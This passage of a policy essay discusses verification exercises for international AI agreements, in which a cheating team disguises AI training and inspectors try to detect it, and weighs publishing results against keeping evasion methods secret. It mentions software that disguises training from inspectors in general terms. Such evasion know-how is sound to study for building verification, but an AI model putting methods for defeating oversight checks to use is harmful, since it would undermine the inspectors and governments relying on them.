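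Shoker (a researcher at OpenAI), Reddie and colleagues suggested a related idea in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (2024). Rival countries could jointly look for dangerous behaviour in AI models, in private exercises similar to diplomatic war games. These exercises would reveal what a model does without revealing how its developers built it. They would not test inspectors, but they could give the countries some practice at working together.

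They would also have to agree on whom to send. At the first official American-Chinese talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the United States brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The talks made little progress. An exercise needs engineers to carry it out and diplomats to settle its rules, so each country should send both.

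### Should the results be public?

The case for secrecy is stronger for AI than for warheads in one respect. Someone who reads about a fake warhead still has to build it, but anyone with the right chips can run published software that disguises training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that research on verification could serve as a guide for evaders.

But secrecy would also shield bad exercises from criticism. Outsiders could not tell whether the cheating team had enough money, whether the inspectors knew too much or whether a sponsor had withheld an embarrassing result. They also could not help fix the weaknesses the exercise revealed.

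As a compromise, the organisers could publish the treaty, the budgets, every verdict and the results for honest hosts, but describe the disguises only in general terms. A trusted panel of the kind Daley suggests could check the unpublished details.

Before they know the results, the sponsors should promise to publish them. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. METR went a little further after a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

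The hardest case is a disguise that fools the inspectors. If new software can defeat it, the organisers could keep it secret for a few months while they fix the problem, and then publish it. If the fix requires replacing every meter or chip, the panel should keep the details secret for longer. It should still announce that the disguise exists and how often it worked, so that no government relies on a check that others know how to beat.
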